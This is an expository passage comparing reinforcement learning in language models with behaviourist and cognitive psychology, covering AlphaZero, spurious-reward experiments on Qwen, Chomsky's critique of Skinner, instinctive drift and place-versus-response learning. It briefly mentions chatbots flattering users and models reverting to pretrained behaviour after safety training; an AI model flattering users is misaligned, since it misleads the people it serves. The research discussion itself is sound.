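Reinforcement learning has built abilities in systems that began with almost none. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with random parameters and the rules of chess, shogi and Go. It played against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became stronger than the best existing programs.

A random player gives every legal move some probability, so a defender of the selection argument could correctly say that training only reweighted games the player could already have played. But with 30 legal moves to choose from each time, a random player would make a particular series of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ tries. Counting that as already having the ability makes the argument worthless, because by that standard no learner can ever gain a new ability.

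AlphaZero had several advantages over a language model in RLVR. Random games of chess sometimes end in a win, so it received useful rewards from the start. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so a small improvement made it win more often. The opponent improved along with it, which raised the standard much as Skinner's trainer did. AlphaZero also searched through possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to predict the moves the search preferred, which were often better than those the network would have chosen alone. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* argues that when training creates abilities, the cause is usually reward combined with something like search, interaction or new information.

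Learning from scratch can fail when rewards are much rarer. DeepMind's earlier system, DQN, learned many Atari games this way but scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. A language model with random parameters would have even worse odds. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write 9716, at one token per digit, about once in 10²⁰ attempts. AlphaZero refutes the claim that reward can never build an ability, but it doesn't show that RLVR builds the abilities of present language models, which start with everything they learned in pretraining.

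### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

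Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text, because no proof existed. The result therefore rules out the crudest view of language models, that they can only repeat what people have already written.

Claude's proof is weak evidence of where the ability came from. A mathematician who proves a theorem usually already had the necessary skills, and Epstein's pigeons solved a new problem with acts they had already learned. Claude may likewise have learned the relevant methods in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may then have made each step reliable enough for a very long argument. Or reinforcement learning may have taught it new methods, in which case the finished proof would look the same.

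Feedback during the work probably mattered as well. Even a model that made one error per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. With Lean, a model can find out which lines fail and rewrite them. This feedback is separate from the reward used in training. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

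To find out what reward contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same guidance, proof checker and amount of computing. If it also found a proof, the reward was not necessary. If it failed, they would still have to find out whether it lacked the mathematics or just couldn't work on one problem for long enough.

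## What the learner brings to training

The same reward may affect two learners differently, depending on what they already tend to do. Psychologists took this more seriously after 1959, when Chomsky attacked Skinner's book on speech, and after 1961, when two animal trainers reported failures that conditioning theory did not predict. AI researchers saw a similar difference in 2025 when they rewarded language models at random, and one family of models became much better at mathematics while others did not.

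### When anything can count as reinforcement

Skinner tried to explain speech by the same factors that governed lever-pressing in his laboratory, mainly the present stimulus and the history of reinforcement. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argued that terms like "stimulus" and "reinforcement" lose their meaning when applied to ordinary speech.

In the laboratory, Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus as one that strengthens a response, such as a rat pressing a bar. Chomsky thought this definition perfectly suitable for comparing schedules of food pellets. But it makes the law of conditioning a tautology, because the law then amounts to the claim that whatever strengthens a response strengthens it. Critics had made much the same objection to Thorndike's law of effect.

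Skinner used the word "reinforcement" much more loosely in his book. He wrote that a child who imitates an aeroplane is automatically reinforced by the sound, an artist by the effect of his works on other people, and a writer by readers who may live centuries later. By then the writer is dead, so their reading can't have strengthened anything he did. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of saying that X wants Y, likes Y or hopes for Y, and that the phrase hid the differences between these.

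Chomsky made the same complaint about stimuli. Skinner explained the remark "Dutch" in front of a painting by subtle properties of the painting. If a visitor instead said that the picture clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, Skinner could only name some other property. We can't predict a response from a stimulus that we can identify only after hearing the response.

If Skinner's followers use "reinforcement" as strictly as in the laboratory, their theory covers very little speech. They can stretch the term to cover all speech, but the theory then no longer explains any of it.

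This objection doesn't apply to RLVR, because a program calculates the reward before anyone knows what effect it will have. It does apply to people who see a chatbot flatter its users and conclude, without looking at the training, that the training must have rewarded flattery.

### Sentences that nobody has rewarded

Chomsky's other argument starts from the fact that people constantly read and understand sentences they have never met before. They even notice the misprints. A behaviourist might say that readers respond to a new sentence as they learned to respond to similar ones. Chomsky replied that the sentences need not be similar in any simple way. Consider two of his examples:

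- Struggling artists can be a nuisance.
- Marking papers can be a nuisance.

In his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky compared "struggling artists can be a nuisance" with "marking papers can be a nuisance". The two sentences have the same endings and the same small words in the same places. But if we replace "can be", the first needs "are" and the second needs "is", because the first is about artists who struggle and the second is about the activity of marking. English speakers get this right without having heard either sentence, so they must know something about structure that the string of words doesn't show.

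Chomsky called this knowledge an internalised grammar. In 1965 he named it competence and distinguished it from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Tolman had drawn a similar distinction between what a rat has learned and what it does. Children acquire such a grammar quickly, mostly from hearing other people talk. Chomsky pointed out that an immigrant's child may learn a second language perfectly from other children in the street, while the parents try hard and never master it. He inferred that the child brings a powerful ability to process what it hears, and that this ability does not come from reinforcement.

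### Two defences of Skinner

Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had studied latent learning with Meehl, replied in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970). He agreed that Skinner's account of speech was a hypothesis nobody had tested directly. But it relied on principles that experiments had established for other behaviour, and he thought it sensible to try these before inventing special ones for speech. He also complained that Chomsky had spent much effort refuting an idea Skinner didn't hold, that reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger. Chomsky had mentioned that Skinner rejected this idea, but still attacked it at length.

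MacCorquodale denied that Skinner had merely renamed wants and meanings, arguing that claims about stimulus control can be tested. If something in the painting prompts the word "Dutch", then changing the painting should change how often visitors say it. This is a fair answer for "Dutch", but it helps less with a visitor who looks at the painting and recalls a camping trip, because we don't know what to change in that case.

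He also argued that simple processes can produce complex behaviour when many of them act together, so the complexity of speech doesn't prove that it needs a different kind of explanation. That is true in general, but a defender of Skinner still has to say which conditioned responses lead people to choose "are" after the artists and "is" after the marking.

David Palmer, in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (2006), defended *Verbal Behavior* as an exercise in interpretation. On this view, Skinner used principles from controlled experiments to make sense of behaviour that couldn't be controlled as tightly, much as biologists use natural selection to explain evolutionary history they can't rerun. Palmer had earlier proposed a more specific role for automatic reinforcement. He suggested in 1996 that a child who already understands speech can hear whether her own words match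 the way other people talk, and that the match is reinforcing. This could gradually replace "goed" with "went" without a parent's help.

Palmer's proposal is much better than reinforcement by future readers because it specifies the reinforcer and when it occurs. But it assumes that the child can already tell when two utterances match in the relevant way. To recognise that her new sentence has the same structure as one she has heard, she needs much of the knowledge that Chomsky wanted explained.

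### How much conditioning contributes to language

Conditioning does affect speech. Chomsky himself mentioned several dozen experiments on adults, most of them successful. For example, if the experimenter says "good" whenever a person says a plural noun, the person uses more of them, usually without noticing.

The best evidence from infants in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) is an experiment published in 2003 by Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West. They had mothers respond to their eight-month-old babies for ten minutes by smiling and moving closer, but not by speaking. In one group, mothers did this whenever the baby made a sound. In the other, they responded in the same ways, but without regard to when the baby made sounds. The babies whose sounds brought a response babbled more, and their babbling was of higher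 quality. Since both groups received similar attention, the timing must have made the difference.

The experiment concerned babbling, so it can't show how a child learns grammar. For grammar, Sturdy and Nicoladis rely mainly on argument. They point out that children's first original sentences are often small variations on sentences they have heard, and that even infants generalise from what they have learned. Reinforcement from parents could therefore explain the gradual growth of grammar, and Sturdy and Nicoladis want researchers to rule out this explanation before proposing another. They accept that some skills, such as turning statements into questions, may need a mechanism that only humans have.

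Chomsky's first objection applies to some of their other claims. They say that most features of other theories of language learning are "compatible" with conditioning, and even suggest that babies condition their parents to use baby talk. But nearly any exchange between two people is compatible with conditioning if any reaction can count as a reinforcer. The babbling experiment is convincing because it compared babies who got the reaction at the right moment with babies who didn't.

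There is also evidence that children don't need careful shaping by their parents. According to Sturdy and Nicoladis, parents in Western Samoa don't simplify their speech for young children, and in some other cultures parents don't address children directly until the children begin to speak. These children still learn to talk. Reinforcement probably helps a child speak more clearly, but nobody has shown that it supplies the grammar.

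### Trained animals that went back to instinct

Keller and Marian Breland were former students of Skinner who trained animals for advertisements, fairs and zoos. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the cases that went wrong.

Trainers used food to teach a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held it tight for several seconds. When it had to deposit two coins to earn its food, it rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, and dipped them in the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse over time, although it never earned any food.

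Pigs did well for weeks or months at a similar task, carrying coins to a bank. Then they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to carry four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

Wild raccoons rub and wash their food, which can remove a crayfish's shell, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards instinctive behaviour when the two are closely related, which they called instinctive drift. They rejected three assumptions that they thought behaviourists had tacitly made: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can connect any response to any stimulus about equally easily.

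These were anecdotes from a business, without control groups, and the Brelands rarely said how often each failure occurred. They did report that about 20% of chickens failed a task that required pecking a plastic capsule off a slide. Those chickens dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor, as if breaking open seed pods. Conditioning can also explain part of the misbehaviour. Since the coins regularly come before food, the animal may learn to treat them as signs of food and handle them accordingly. But instinct is still needed to explain why a raccoon rubs the coin while a pig roots it.

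Language models can also return to pretrained behaviour after safety training. But by then they are usually no longer being rewarded for the trained behaviour, whereas the raccoon could have earned food at any time by letting go.

### Tastes go with illness, lights with shock

John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested the third assumption in 1966, using punishments instead of rewards. Thirsty rats licked a spout that gave them sweetened water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some rats ill, with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. Afterwards they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

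This crossover suggests that the rats must have connected certain cues more readily with certain consequences. If they had just noticed tastes more easily than lights, taste would have been the better warning in both groups. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, it would have worked better with both cues. Several journals rejected the paper. According to Garcia (1981), some reviewers said the experiment had too many treatments and others said too few. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets and got the same pattern, with rats connecting illness to the pellets' taste and shock to their size.

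*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) points out that the 1966 experiment had no control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of any unusual taste for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, without the rat having learned any connection. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon wear off. In 1981 they ruled out these effects as an explanation. Each experimental rat received one cue, either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either a shock or an injection that made it ill. The next day it received the other treatment without a cue, so all of these rats had experienced both. Control rats received only harmless injections. A few days later the rats could choose between plain water and a spout that produced their cue.

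| Cue on the first day | Shock followed | Illness followed |
|---|---|---|
| Flash of light | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Taste of saccharin | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

An adult rat could have learned from its own meals that illness tends to follow food. To test this, Domjan and colleagues used five-day-old pups. Rats that young can't yet see or hear, so the experimenters replaced the light with a cardboard floor. The pups connected the taste with illness and the cardboard with shock, and so did one-day-old pups. Domjan considers a strong genetic basis more plausible than learning in the womb. He estimates that researchers have published fewer than a dozen studies of the full effect, which is few for a result that appears in so many textbooks.

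### Rewards that contain no information

In language models, the clearest evidence that a reward's effect depends on the learner comes from rewards from which a model should learn nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards and measured how much its score on MATH500 rose.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
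|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

For Qwen, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But the rewards that worked for Qwen often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

In theory, a random reward should have no effect on average. Under the simple update rule given earlier, Δθ = α · R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y|x), if R has the average γ whatever the answer is, then the average update is

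E[Δθ] = αγ Σ p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = αγ ∇ Σ p(y|x) = αγ ∇1 = 0

The second step works because p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Lucky answers become more likely and unlucky ones less likely, but these changes cancel out over many rounds.

Unlike this simple rule, GRPO, the algorithm that Shao and colleagues used, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. This doesn't affect the argument, but GRPO also uses clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a certain proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so clipping never stops it from rising, but it does stop it from falling below about 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.05 meets the limit in both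 directions, at 0.06 and 0.04. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits only the falls of the more likely token. The model therefore gradually becomes even more likely to write what it already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over different continuations. It also warns that a model with low entropy can settle on a poor solution. Lowering entropy therefore helps only if the model's usual approach is good.

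Qwen2.5-Math did have such an approach. It often wrote a Python program as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the program, and its answers were right much more often when they included code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% before training to over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. The Brelands' "dancing chicken" is a close parallel. Chickens had to stand on a platform for about fifteen seconds to get food, and more than half of them began to scratch the floor vigorously while they waited. Scratching is part of how chickens look for food, and the training strengthened it even though it had no effect on whether they were fed. Qwen's code had no effect on a random reward either, although it was useful and the scratching was not.

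### Did Qwen remember the answers?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen's pretraining text included the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word about 55% of the time. It could not do this for questions from a test that appeared after the model's release. The researchers then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in its pretraining text. They compared correct rewards, random rewards, rewards for every wrong answer, and rewards for a popular wrong answer. Only correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond its starting level.

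*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall after training on spurious rewards. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had only begun to write code more often would also get some new questions right, so this method may mistake improved reasoning for memory.

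*Exploration vs Exploitation* tries to avoid memorisation by using training problems that don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen's own training data. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the training problems, but the main concern is whether it had memorised the test questions.

Memorised answers and the code habit could both have contributed to the higher score. The random reward carried no information about mathematics, so whatever raised the score must have been in Qwen already, as with the openings "Okay" and "Alright" that raised base models' scores without any training. If Qwen already had a useful method, training brought out an ability, but if it had memorised the test answers, the higher score is weak evidence of ability.

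The content of the rewards still mattered in this experiment. Correct rewards gave the largest gain even on MATH500, and they were the only ones that worked on the new arithmetic problems. But a researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5 and MATH500 may see a large improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

### One style of answer takes over

Nobody outside the company knows exactly what text Qwen learned from. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They mixed general mathematical text with several collections of solved problems, each in its own style. The solutions in one collection were all short Python programs, and those in another were in ordinary sentences, so the researchers could tell from the form of an answer which collection the model was imitating.

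Before reinforcement learning, the models answered in a mixture of these styles. Zhao and colleagues then rewarded them for correct answers to the grade-school problems in GSM8K. One style soon took over almost completely, often within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose at the same time. That style was usually, though not always, the one that had been most successful at the start. Models of different sizes could also end up with different styles after learning from the same text, with smaller models tending towards code and larger ones towards sentences.

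This example supports the selection argument in a case where researchers know all of the learner's pretraining text. Still, training did more than select a style. Training on the easy GSM8K problems also improved the models' results on harder ones, and a model can learn to make fewer mistakes within a style it already had. The models were tiny by current standards, and much of their pretraining text consisted of questions with worked answers, which most developers would use for fine-tuning. A model pretrained mainly on ordinary web pages may not have such distinct styles for fine-tuning to select.

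### Habits that make reward useful

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same training helps some models more than others. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen ended at about 60% correct and Llama at about 30%.

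Before training, Qwen already did four things more often than Llama: it checked its results, gave up on failing approaches, set intermediate goals, and worked backwards from the target. These habits could explain the difference, but so could much else about the two models. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama the habits and trained it again.

They first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display the habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. It did about as well when the solutions showed the habits but reached wrong answers. It didn't benefit in this way when meaningless filler of similar length replaced the reasoning. So the improvement didn't come just from copying correct solutions or having room to write longer answers.

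In another experiment, the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text that they had selected and rewritten to contain more of the four habits. Llama again improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, while a version trained on similar text without the habits didn't.

These experiments are good evidence that the habits cause the difference on Countdown. They don't show that a model must have them before reward can help. Llama improved somewhat without them, and a longer training run might have made rare habits common. Countdown also suits these habits unusually well, because a player can check any attempt with simple arithmetic. The outward signs of a habit aren't enough, as Zhang and colleagues found when they inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule.

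### Inborn structure and learned structure

Qwen and Llama resemble two of the Brelands' species, since the same training affected them differently, but the differences have different origins. A one-day-old rat already connects taste with illness, so that tendency is probably innate. Qwen's parameters began as random numbers, and training on text gave it the habit of writing code.

Domjan describes two ways to find out whether experience produced such a tendency. One can test animals too young to have had much experience, or raise them where every cue is paired equally often with every consequence. He chose the first because the second is so hard to arrange for a rat, though it is possible for a language model. Zhao and colleagues chose everything their models read, and Gandhi and colleagues changed part of what Llama read. Wang and colleagues replaced a single word, "okay", with "chicken".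 In these experiments, researchers could trace what the model brought to later training, or to a prompt, back to the text it had read.

Chomsky's case against Skinner requires only that something other than reinforcement supplies the structure, not that grammar is innate. In his review of Skinner, Chomsky allowed that the child's special ways of processing information might be largely innate, or might develop through learning or maturation. In 1967 he wrote that he would now be less hesitant about the rationalist alternative.

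Language models support the more modest claim, because a base model writes new grammatical sentences before anyone has rewarded an answer. Calling pretraining reinforcement because each update makes the correct next word more likely would stretch the term in just the way Chomsky complained about. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct word whatever the model would have written itself, whereas a reward can come only after the model produces something worth rewarding.

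The models also weaken one part of Chomsky's argument. He thought it pointless to say that people understand new sentences by generalising from familiar ones. A base model generalises from its training text, and it handles pairs like the artists and the papers well. Chomsky was right that no simple kind of similarity would be enough, but a large network can learn a complicated kind.

This doesn't show that children learn the same way. Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, while a child may hear about 100 million words by the early teens, so a nativist can argue that children need innate help because they hear so little. Models don't start from nothing either, since their designers choose the network's structure and learning rule. But Llama and Qwen are very similar in both, so these choices are unlikely to explain why random rewards helped only one of them.

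An animal trainer has to take instinct as given, but developers who find that a model lacks a useful habit can train it on different text, as Gandhi and colleagues did with Llama. So even if reinforcement learning only brings out what a model already has, some earlier stage of training put it there, and researchers can change the training text to study how that happened.

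## Why the answer depends on the learner's starting state

The same reward can affect a learner differently at different times, depending on what it has already learned and what it can use in its surroundings. Psychologists came to accept this about rats in the 1950s, after a dispute over whether rats learn places or turns. Recent experiments on language models suggest a similar answer to whether reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities or adds new ones.

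### A place or a turn

In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues tested his view against Hull's in a plus-shaped maze. They released rats from the north or south arm and put food in the east or west arm. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the two tasks they used. In the place task the food was always in the same arm, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the response task the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it.

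Both sides assumed that rats would learn the more natural task faster, so Tolman's side expected the place task to be easier and Hull's side expected the response task to be easier. Tolman's rats learned the place task much faster.

Blodgett, a former doctoral student of Tolman's, and McCutchan soon got the opposite result. In their version, the start and the food never moved during training, so a rat could succeed either by going to the place or by making the turn. Its behaviour looked the same in both cases, and only a later probe trial could distinguish the two.

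In the version of the probe that other researchers adopted, a rat first learns to run from the north arm to food in the west arm, which takes a right turn. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm. A rat that has learned the place turns left into the west arm, while a rat that has learned the turn goes right into the east arm.

Blodgett and McCutchan tested their rats by moving the only landmark near the maze, a reflecting disc ten inches wide, to the opposite side of the room. Most of the rats still made their usual turn. A follower of Tolman could object that one disc gives a rat very little from which to build a map. Running towards the disc would not be clear evidence of a map either, because the rat may just have connected a stimulus with a response. Later experimenters therefore surrounded the maze with several objects and moved the rat instead.

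### What decided the result

Laboratories ran versions of these tasks for about a decade, and some found that place learning dominated while others found that response learning did. The results made more sense once researchers compared the conditions. The table includes some later findings, mainly on stress and the time between trials.

| Condition | Favours the place | Favours the turn |
|---|---|---|
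| Amount of training | A little | A great deal |
| Visible landmarks | Many | Few or none |
| Stress | Low | High, for example after restraint or the smell of a predator |
| Time between trials | About 30 seconds | 15 to 30 minutes |

Rats learn the response task more slowly when there are more landmarks around the maze, possibly because they keep returning to the place where they last found food. Rats that swim through a flooded maze are an exception to the pattern. They often begin with no preference, or with a preference for the turn, and the stress of swimming may be the reason.

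Tolman anticipated much of this in his 1948 paper. He suggested that a rat may have a broad map or a narrow "strip-map" of a single route. A strip-map is no help when the rat starts from somewhere new. He listed four causes of narrow maps: brain damage, too few landmarks, too many repetitions of the same route, and very strong motivation or frustration. His theory could therefore accommodate Blodgett's result. But a map that contains only a right turn is hard to distinguish from Hull's habit.

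In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the experiments and argued that a rat uses all the relevant cues, and that the importance of each kind depends on how much of it there is and how well the rat can sense it. He concluded that nothing "in the nature of a rat" makes it a place learner or a response learner. He thought further attempts to prove otherwise would be "fruitless", and psychologists published few afterwards.

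The answer "it depends" is useful only when someone can say in advance what it depends on. Neither side had won, but Restle's conclusion met this standard because it made predictions. For example, if an experimenter hides the landmarks, more rats should rely on the turn.

### Two kinds of learning in one brain

Decades later, neuroscientists used these mazes to test whether different parts of the brain support different kinds of memory. When they temporarily switched off the hippocampus, rats on the probe trial mostly made the familiar turn, but when they switched off the dorsolateral striatum, rats mostly went to the familiar place.

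Experiments with the two separate tasks gave matching results. Damage to the hippocampus impaired learning in the place task but not in the response task, and damage to the dorsolateral striatum did the reverse. Together, these results are better evidence than either alone. Poor performance in the place task could, by itself, mean that hippocampal damage made the rats less hungry or less able to run. But the response task requires the same appetite and running, and rats with hippocampal damage learned it normally.

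A rat can also learn both the place and the turn at once. *Place versus response learning revisited* describes experiments in which researchers trained rats on a radial maze, whose arms spread out from the centre like spokes, and then rearranged it to test each kind of learning separately. Well-trained rats showed strong learning of both. So a rat that makes the turn on a probe trial may still know the place, because the probe shows only which kind of learning controls the rat's behaviour on that trial.

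The two systems sometimes compete, so switching off the hippocampus can make rats learn the response task faster. Stress may favour turns in the same indirect way, by impairing place memory. The division between maps in the hippocampus and habits in the striatum isn't strict, however, because the inner part of the striatum also supports place learning. Hull and Tolman each described a real kind of learning but wrongly treated it as the basic one.

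### Reward at the edge of a model's ability

Restle concluded that experiments disagreed because their conditions differed. This is a more useful parallel for language models than the two brain systems, which have no obvious counterpart in a model. For language models, an important condition is how close the model already is to solving the task.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with models whose whole training they controlled. The models had only 100 million parameters and learned from computer-generated word problems. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem needs, and pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. They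 counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which removes most of the lucky guesses that inflate pass@k elsewhere.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the score on the first attempt but never raised pass@128, whichever range the model had trained on. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. On harder problems, the result depended on the training range. The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, and training on problems in that range raised pass@128 both there and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were much too hard did not bring such gains, presumably because the model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

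As in Skinner's shaping of a pigeon, learning to produce the shorter solutions reliably seems to have brought longer ones within reach.

Zhang and colleagues say that reward adds ability at the model's "edge of competence". The phrase could easily become circular, like Thorndike's satisfying states, if researchers located the edge by looking for where training had worked. In this experiment, Zhang's team located it before training by testing the base model. They recommend that developers do the same and train on problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts.

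Another experiment varied the model's pretraining data, which included problems of every length in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at all lengths. The model learned to solve longer problems of the second kind, even with 20 operations, when that kind had made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it had made up 0.1% or less.

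A defender of elicitation can reply that the model already knew how to write long solutions and only had to apply that skill to a new kind of story. Zhang and colleagues found that correct solutions to the longer problems often had a different structure from those in the first kind of story, so the model was not simply copying them. But long problems can have many more structures than short ones, so we should expect some difference. It is safer to conclude that reward greatly extended a skill the model already had to a small degree, and could not do so when the model lacked that skill entirely.

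### When the parts are there but the whole is not

Qu proposes two measurements that should show, before training, what reinforcement learning is likely to do. One is full-solution support, or how often complete correct solutions appear when the base model makes as many attempts as researchers can afford. The other is coverage of primitive skills, the component steps that researchers can test separately. If a model carries out step j correctly with probability q_j when someone gives it everything it needs for that step, its coverage of a problem is

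c = min q_j

Coverage is the model's success rate on its weakest step. A model that gets three steps right 99% of the time and a fourth 20% of the time has a coverage of 20%. The two measurements give four cases.

| | The model can do every step | The model fails at some step |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete solutions appear in sampling** | Reward can make them more common | The tests need checking, since the model may use another method or remember the answer |
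| **Complete solutions almost never appear** | The model has to learn to combine its skills | The model first needs to learn the missing skill |

As with the reach claim, support depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model.

Qu tested the idea on three small models using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 0 following 9. Applying F and then G to 47105 gives 71054 and then 01054. The opposite order gives 71057. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G.

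The models first learned F and G separately, until they carried out each almost perfectly. Some versions then saw 100 or 300 worked combinations. All versions received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved on the first attempt before and after this training.

| Model | No combinations seen | 100 combinations | 300 combinations |
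|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6 → 45 | 75 → 99 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 48 | 55 → 98 | 96 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 5 → 31 | 19 → 87 |

Both Qwen models had mastered the two skills, but reinforcement learning could not teach them to combine the skills when they never produced a complete solution. A hundred examples were enough for them to start learning to combine them. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems that Qwen3 solved at least once in 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make existing successes reliable.

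Gemma looks like an exception, because it improved although it had solved none of the 150 test problems beforehand. Qu then checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, or one in about 21,000. At that rate, there was about a 64% chance that none of the 9,600 attempts at the test problems would succeed. So reward may need only very rare successes to start from, and a test of ordinary size can miss them.

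The measure of primitive skills predicted the results less well. Other versions learned F alone and then saw G only inside 300 worked combinations. They almost always failed when asked to carry out G by itself, but they succeeded in 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts at whole problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 17% to 40%. They had apparently learned G in a form that the separate test did not detect. Full-solution support predicted whether training would work in these experiments, and Qu accepts that nobody has yet shown that measuring primitive skills improves the prediction.

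This helps to explain why reward worked for Yuan and colleagues, whose starting model already combined two functions correctly in some of its attempts.

### Reward before pretraining is finished

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning at the end, after pretraining and often after supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of applying it earlier. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, a fifth of it high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy in several ways: with reinforcement learning alone, with supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, and with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

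After only 4 billion tokens, reward alone raised the model's score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the model trained by reward alone did about as well on the first attempt as one trained with the usual sequence, despite never having seen a worked solution during fine-tuning.

For some copies saved before 10 billion tokens, training worked or failed depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. The scores above come from runs that worked. In one example at 4 billion tokens, a successful run and a failed one had almost identical rewards during training, but on new problems the failed run earned little beyond the partial reward for using the right format.

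The order of training also mattered. Reinforcement learning alone raised both the first-attempt score and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning, it still raised the first-attempt score but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined what the model had learned from them. They conclude that the narrowing other researchers blame on reinforcement learning comes largely from the supervised stage before it.

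That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Yue and colleagues' base models overtook versions trained directly by reward, with no supervised stage in between, though often only when k was above 32, so a test that stopped there would miss it. Bansal and colleagues can answer that Yue's base models had probably seen far more worked mathematics in pretraining, which would have much the same effect as a supervised stage. That is plausible and fits the idea that the starting state matters, but Bansal and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it.

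They did test the effect of pretraining text in another way. On the harder competition problems in MATH, reward alone did worse than the usual sequence, so they tried two remedies. A model with four times as many parameters started with higher scores but gained no more from reward. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining made its gains much larger. In general, models that solved more problems within a given number of attempts before training also solved more afterwards.

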